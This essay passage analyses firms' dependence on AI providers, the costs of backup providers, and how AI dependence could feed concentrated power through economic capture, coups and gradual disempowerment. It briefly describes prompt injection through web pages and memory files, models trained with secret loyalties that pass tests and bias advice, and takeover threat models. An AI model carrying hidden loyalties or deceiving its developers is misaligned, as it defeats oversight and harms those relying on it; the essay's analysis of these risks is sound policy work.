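Forced openness has worked before. In 1956 the telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Corrigan cites research that found this led to 15% more follow-on innovation in fields outside telecommunications. AT&T could not respond as the provider in the model does, because the settlement set the price of the patents at zero and barred the company from entering other industries.

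### Open-weight and public models as backups

An open-weight model can protect a firm against being cut off by a provider, since no developer can switch off a copy the firm has already downloaded. The leading open models are about three months behind the best closed ones, which makes them good enough for a great deal of work. But the firm also needs chips to run the model. If it plans to rent them only in an emergency, it may have to compete for them with thousands of other customers who planned to do the same. Reserving chips in advance is safer, but the firm pays for them even when nobody uses them.

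Publicly owned models could serve firms and public bodies that cannot afford this. Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is fully open, including its training data. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and is far less capable than frontier models, so it could handle basic office work but would not replace a good coding agent. National programmes for larger models face the same shortage of chips. A public service also gives power to the government that runs it. A newspaper that investigates ministers might not want to depend on the government for AI, unless an independent body ran the service, as with some public broadcasters.

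Subsidies for private AI services can leave customers paying more. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a government pays customers 0.5 for each unit of use. For some values of *k*, the provider responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and becoming less open. Customers then pay 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice as much as before. Public spending on additional computing capacity avoids this problem because it gives customers another supplier.

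### American firms and Chinese models

Many American firms already use open-weight models from China, which has raised worries in Washington about a new kind of dependence. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on it. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

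IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it has deployed. Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

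DoorDash told the committees that it could stop using most of these models almost immediately but would need about six months to replace one it had built into a larger system. This is rare direct evidence of how long switching takes and how much that varies within one company. DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so the long delay would come from its own system.

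If a provider stopped its service overnight, the firm in the earlier example, which loses $400,000 a day while it moves, would lose about $72 million over a six-month migration. A company that runs a downloaded model can keep using it during those months, so the developer has little power to threaten its present operations. The company depends on the developer mainly for new versions. The chairmen report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm affected by such restrictions would fall behind its competitors gradually, so it would have time to look for another model.

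The US government could force companies to switch models sooner than the Chinese government could. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. If that happened, a contractor that relied on such a model might have to replace it by a legal deadline, even though its copy still worked.

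Owning a copy does not remove the developer's influence over what the model does. A Chinese developer could train a model to favour certain political views or to write insecure code in particular circumstances, and ordinary tests might not reveal it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, which would have shown Cursor's customers what they were using. They also want an American initiative to build open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote such models was already advancing in Congress in September. If the initiative produced good models, firms in every country would have another option, including those that worry about depending on American providers.

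### Security and privacy

Making data easier to move also makes it easier to steal. Marro and Torr warn that a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords, and that people are less likely to notice this when the agent transfers data unsupervised. Exported memory is especially sensitive because it may contain remarks about colleagues or customers who never agreed to the transfer. An attacker could also hide instructions in a memory file, which the new assistant would treat as information about its user.

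A firm that uses two providers gives confidential material to both. If each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 2%. If a leak costs $5 million, the second provider adds an expected cost of about $50,000 a year. The material can also leak from a router run by another company. Firms can limit these risks by testing the backup with invented or anonymised files and by requiring a person to approve large exports.

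### Is a second provider worth the cost?

The firm whose agents produce $1 million of work a day pays its provider $1 million a month and would lose $14 million from a sudden withdrawal. Suppose it keeps a second provider ready. Adapting its systems costs $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year over four years. Testing the backup after each new model release costs $200,000 a year, and the firm loses $100,000 a year in discounts by sending some of its work elsewhere. Security reviews and the added risk of a leak cost another $100,000 a year. The backup costs $700,000 a year in total.

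| | One provider | Tested second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the backup | None | $700,000 |
| Time to switch | 30 days | 2 days |
| Lost output after a sudden withdrawal | $12 million | $800,000 |
| Remaining cost of moving | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Total loss from a withdrawal | $14 million | $1 million |

The backup saves $13 million if the provider withdraws its service, so it pays for itself when the chance of a withdrawal is above 5.4% a year. If the second provider would also be unavailable in three cases out of ten, because of a government order or a chip shortage, the threshold rises to 7.7%. If a contract reliably guaranteed 30 days' notice, the firm would lose only $3 million from a withdrawal without a backup and $200,000 with one, and the threshold would be 25%.

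Few firms face a 5% chance of a sudden cut-off every year, but the backup can be useful even if the firm is never cut off. The firm spends $12 million a year on AI, so if a credible alternative lets it refuse a 6% price increase, it saves $720,000, slightly more than the backup costs.

A firm with a hundredth of this output would lose $140,000 from a withdrawal, or $10,000 if it had a backup. Its testing costs would not shrink in proportion. If the backup cost $35,000 a year, it would be worth the expense only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal were above 27%. The firm would do better to keep its own copies of its prompts and tests, and to spend a day or two a year checking that they work with another model.

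## What dependence adds to scenarios of concentrated power

Keeping a second provider ready can protect a firm from its main one, but it does little about a larger worry that advanced AI could let a few people make decisions nobody else can check or contest. Power is far less concentrated than that today. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns even 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

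Dependence on AI could help to change this by four routes:

| Route | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider captures the economy's income | AI does much of the economy's work | The provider can charge far more than its costs | Governments fail to tax or regulate the profits away |
| A provider gains political influence | A state builds essential functions around the provider | The state cannot replace it during a dispute | The state cannot force it to keep working |
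| A government or faction takes over the providers | It gains control of the main companies | It uses them against people who rely on AI | Courts, legislatures and employees fail to stop it |
| People lose bargaining power | AI replaces them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers | Institutions have less reason to serve them | Elections and protest do not make up for the loss |

A route to concentrated power fails if any of its steps fails. If three steps were independent and each had an even chance of happening, all three would happen only one time in eight. But the steps are probably related, because AI that could do most of the economy's work would also be good at lobbying and surveillance. Dependence on a provider may be necessary for a route, may be sufficient to complete it, or may only make the outcome faster or more likely.

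### Capturing the economy's income

When machines replace workers, more income goes to the owners of capital and less to wages. AI could replace workers in many occupations at once, and Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in the AI market could then become an "unprecedented accumulation of power". But the extra income could also go to chip makers or to the firms that use AI, not only to AI providers.

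In earlier industries, users often benefited most. Narayanan and Kapur describe the fibre boom of the late 1990s, when the capacity of telecom networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value, and most of the benefit went to businesses that used the networks. The chip manufacturer TSMC, however, kept high margins in a similarly expensive industry because it had a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips.

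Suppose AI does work worth $10 trillion a year to customers and costs $2 trillion to run. An open-weight model does the work 90% as well at the same running cost, so customers who used it would keep $7 trillion. They will pay the best provider up to $3 trillion, which leaves it $1 trillion before research costs. If switching would cost them another $500 billion a year, the provider can earn $1.5 trillion, or about 1% of the world's output. Now suppose no other model can do the work, and customers would keep only $1 trillion by having people do it. They will pay up to $9 trillion, and the provider earns $7 trillion.

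Dependence is necessary for this route, because customers with an equally good alternative would not pay such prices. Switching costs only speed up the process. In the example, they add $500 billion to the provider's profit, while the loss of every competing model adds trillions.

No provider is close to this position. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 0.03% of the world's output, and it would have to grow roughly fortyfold to reach 1%. Its revenue has been growing so fast that this is less remote than it sounds. But even a company with 5% of the world's output would have to pay taxes and obey the law. Its income would give it unchecked power only if it could also influence the governments that tax and regulate it.

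### A state that cannot do without its provider

A provider that runs a state's benefit payments, tax collection or air defence could threaten to stop. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that such a threat would fail against a powerful home government, which can damage the provider's other business while looking for a replacement. A state can also seize a data centre and the models on its machines, and prosecute executives who resist.

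Small foreign states have no such power over an American company. They could face real demands, but the June export order showed that much of the leverage over them would belong to the American government.

Taxes could give providers another hold over governments. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. Suppose a government collects $5 trillion a year, with $1 trillion of it from each of three AI companies. If one of them moved half its taxable profits abroad, the government could lose $500 billion a year. The government would be reluctant to offend that company, although it could instead tax data centres, which are much harder to move.

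In the same scenario, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with another AI company, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the plan to block the merger is dropped without any threat from Apex. The models are biased towards Apex, but too subtly for less advanced models to detect.

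Dependence is necessary for a provider's threats to work, but it is not sufficient, since a state can compel the provider. Biased advice works even if nothing prevents users from switching providers, because trust and a large advantage in ability can be enough. Asking a second provider's model would help only if that model were good enough to find the bias. Dependence strengthens the influence of biased advice, since a state whose systems are all built on one model would take months to remove it even after discovering that it was biased.

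### A government or faction takes over the providers

The state's power over companies protects it from AI providers, but a government could also use that power to make providers help it escape the limits on its authority. Such a government could act as quickly as Washington did with the June export order. With lasting control over the main providers, it could read what journalists ask their assistants, cut off an opposition party's access or change the answers voters get.

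Courts might stop a government from cutting off an opposition party's AI services, but perhaps too late. If a court took 27 days, as in the Pentagon dispute, a party that lost its services three weeks before an election would get a court order only after the vote. The cut-off would do much less harm if the party had a tested open-weight model on its own machines. Dependence is necessary for this kind of pressure, because a government gains little by withdrawing a service that people can easily replace.

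A military coup would not require the public to depend on AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable models. Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. A leader with many obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to agree.

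Secret loyalties could give the same power to someone outside the government. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in every test while secretly serving their interests. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until the armed forces used one of them. This could happen even if the armed forces were not locked in to that company's models.

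Dependence on a few AI providers can make a coup easier but does not cause one by itself. It can weaken resistance, because opponents who rely on the same AI services may lose them when they most need to organise. A faction also has fewer companies to take over. However, 80,000 Hours points out that mature democracies almost never have coups, and armed forces have good reason to test autonomous weapons carefully. Closer government supervision of AI companies, the most obvious remedy, makes it harder for their executives to seize power but may make it easier for officials.

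### When institutions need AI more than people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, shops need customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments' needs have given even autocrats a reason to educate their people. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in schools and the rule of law helped lead to democracy after two generations. If AI did most of the work of employees, soldiers and officials, people would lose influence that they now have even without voting or protesting.

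Strikers' bargaining power can fall sharply when AI can do part of their work. Suppose a strike stops $1 million of output a day and saves the employer $200,000 in wages, for a net loss of $800,000. If AI can take over 70% of the strikers' work at little cost, the employer loses only $300,000 of output, and its net loss falls to $100,000. The strikers have lost seven eighths of their leverage, even though the employer still needs people for 30% of the work.

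The best historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments often have less reason to listen to the public. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can apparently keep a government serving its people after it loses one reason to do so, though Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

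Dependence on a few providers is neither necessary nor sufficient for this route. People would still lose bargaining power if employers could choose among a hundred competing providers. Competition could even speed this up, because cheap AI gives each firm a reason to replace workers before its rivals do. Dependence does affect who gains the power that workers lose. In the strike example, the employer gains it if it can easily change AI providers. If the employer is locked in to one provider, that provider can threaten to stop 70% of the work, much as the strikers once could.

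Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and change the rules, and they may react to what they expect AI to do before it happens. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of mass unemployment could likewise lead to strikes or strict laws while most people still have jobs.

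This is a strong objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Strikes and protests work best while institutions still need the people who take part, so the outcome may depend on whether people react before AI has replaced them.

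### Models that outsiders cannot use

All four routes become more plausible if a few people have much better AI than everyone else. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. Some of the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

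These sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap is, but there is public evidence that it exists. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

A company that keeps an AI model to itself gains power from it without making anyone depend on it. An insurer that has never used the model loses nothing when the company refuses to sell it, so the refusal gives the company no leverage over the insurer. The company could still use the model to trade shares, design better chips or find flaws in other organisations' software, none of which would require outsiders to sign a contract or give in to a threat.

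The usual remedies for lock-in do not help with a model that a company keeps for its own use. A router cannot send requests to it, and an insurer does not gain access by using ten providers instead of one. Outsiders first need to know what the model can do and what the company uses it for. 80,000 Hours suggests that companies should disclose this, that governments should protect whistleblowers, and that several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors, should have access to a model that is too dangerous for general release.

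Commercial pressure also works against secrecy. Anthropic cannot pay its large computing bills with a model that earns nothing. But Mills describes how AI companies could earn money without losing their advantage. They could keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business. A drug company, for example, might buy a promising molecule without using the model that designed it.

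For now, exclusive access to such models is split between Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with each other. Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models. No one company is far ahead of everybody else, but this could still leave two companies and one government with abilities that no newspaper, opposition party or foreign state can match.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have good reasons to hold these models back. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can also lose control of a model that it uses for its own research. Withholding a model protects the public from some misuse, but it also gives the company a model that the public can't use.

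### Why power might stay dispersed

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, xAI has risen quickly, and open-weight models are strong, so there is some reason to expect that no company will stay in front for long. If a leading provider raised its prices sharply or imposed political conditions, many customers could go elsewhere.

Governments can tax, regulate or break up a provider long before it controls much of the economy. Nearly everyone who is powerful today would also lose from extreme concentration, including rival companies, politicians and most of the very rich. These groups have time to respond if AI changes society slowly, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change much more slowly, which limits how quickly AI affects society.

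*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. In medicine, one of the essay's examples, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. A better model does not shorten a trial by itself, so someone also has to change how trials work.

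If organisations adopt AI slowly, a provider would find it very hard to capture much of the world's income quickly, because millions of organisations would have to reorganise their work around its model before a competitor caught up. Voters and workers would keep their bargaining power for years, and antitrust cases that take five years might still be of some use.

The argument is weaker when applied to a coup or a cyberattack, because a small group doesn't need society to adopt anything. It might need only to automate part of one army or break into one government's network. State power that stops a company from dominating a government also lets that government dominate the company.

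Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but the news about unreleased models makes this less certain. Open-weight models are about three months behind the best models that closed providers sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models in reserve, the gap between what the public and the companies can use is larger, and nobody outside the companies can measure it.

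### Could automated research end competition?

Competition keeps power dispersed only as long as competitors can catch up. AI that does AI research could prevent them from catching up, because the company with the best model would also improve its models fastest. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It can keep widening the leader's advantage as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly.

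Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research five times as fast. Over the next three months, it makes as much progress as it previously would have in fifteen. Its competitor then reaches the same point and speeds up equally. The leader is still three months ahead, but that lead now represents five times as much progress. Today, a customer might tolerate a model that is three months behind, but find one that is fifteen months behind useless for the same work.

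The speed-up depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *a* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*a*).

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research speeds up only 1.8-fold, because the other half takes as long as before. If it does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the speedup is 5.3-fold. The need to run experiments on scarce chips could keep the share of work that AI speeds up low, even if AI became excellent at having ideas and writing code.

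Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do enough of the work. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved very quickly. When they asked frontier agents to carry out AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is direct evidence about the agents they tested, but Mills's sources describe rapid advances in AI research by models that outsiders cannot test. Both accounts can be right if the unreleased models are much better.

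Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden break "highly implausible" and expect the frontier to stay competitive. They point out that knowledge has spread quickly between AI companies, which have made their main advances at nearly the same time. Automating AI research could slow this spread. At present, a newcomer can learn how the leader works by hiring its staff. A commenter on the LessWrong post *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, because few people would know anything worth telling. Someone could still obtain the leader's secrets by copying the model itself.

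A country with an overwhelming lead in AI would still need time to gain a dominant share of the world economy. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether the leading country could do this without attacking anyone. Suppose it starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce half the world's output after about five years and 99% after about 25. If its competitors matched its growth after three months, its share would have risen only to about 26%. Growth that kept accelerating would shorten these times considerably.

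Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what could happen after a project becomes the first to build AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The outcomes range from competitors soon catching up, with little changed, to the project becoming a de facto world government. Customer lock-in makes little difference to the second outcome, because a company with that much of an advantage would no longer need customers.

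To slow the feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest making companies share their research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most intelligent tools. Both measures would help competitors keep up. But if a model is too dangerous to release, its developer will want to keep outsiders from getting quick access to it.

### Would fewer providers be easier to make safe?

If only one company developed frontier AI, it would not have to cut corners on safety to keep up with a competitor. Fewer people would have access to AI capabilities that could help them make biological weapons, and inspectors could focus on one company. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously, but is unsure whether concentration would reduce the other risks from AI overall.

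Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose each of four competing providers has a 2% chance a year of accidentally causing a catastrophe. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that at least one does is 7.8%. If a single provider replaced them and could work more carefully, cutting its risk to 1%, the world would be much safer from accidents. But suppose there is also a 7% chance a year that the provider's leaders, or a government that controls them, abuse their unchecked position. The total risk is then 7.9%, about the same as with four providers. The abuse could also last much longer than an ordinary dictatorship, because AI systems do not age and strikes would have little effect in an automated economy.

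A single provider might not be safer from accidents. Every customer would use models with the same flaws, and no competitor's model could be used to find them. The provider would also lose some of the pressure that makes companies correct their mistakes. In 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its data terms after OpenAI had offered better ones. Employees who objected to a single provider's conduct would have no competitor to move to.

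The transition to a single provider could also be dangerous. If companies and governments believed that one project would soon control everything, each would have more reason to take risks to make sure it was theirs. In the Apex scenario, the American government combines the country's AI companies because it fears losing the race with China, but such a merger would not end that race.

Governments can reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety without reducing the number of providers. If a law requires every company to run the same safety tests, each can run them without falling behind the others, and the companies need no antitrust exemption. Independent audits of what a model has learned to pursue can reveal whether it would deceive its developers or secretly serves one of them.

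Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would give each country better alternatives if a provider cut it off, and make it harder for one government to control everyone's access. It would also give thieves more places to attack. If ten organisations held copies of a dangerous model and each had a 1% chance a year of losing one, the chance of at least one theft a year would be nearly 10%. Auditors and foreign governments could avoid holding copies by testing the model on the developer's machines, but the developer could then cut them off, so a law or treaty would have to guarantee their access.
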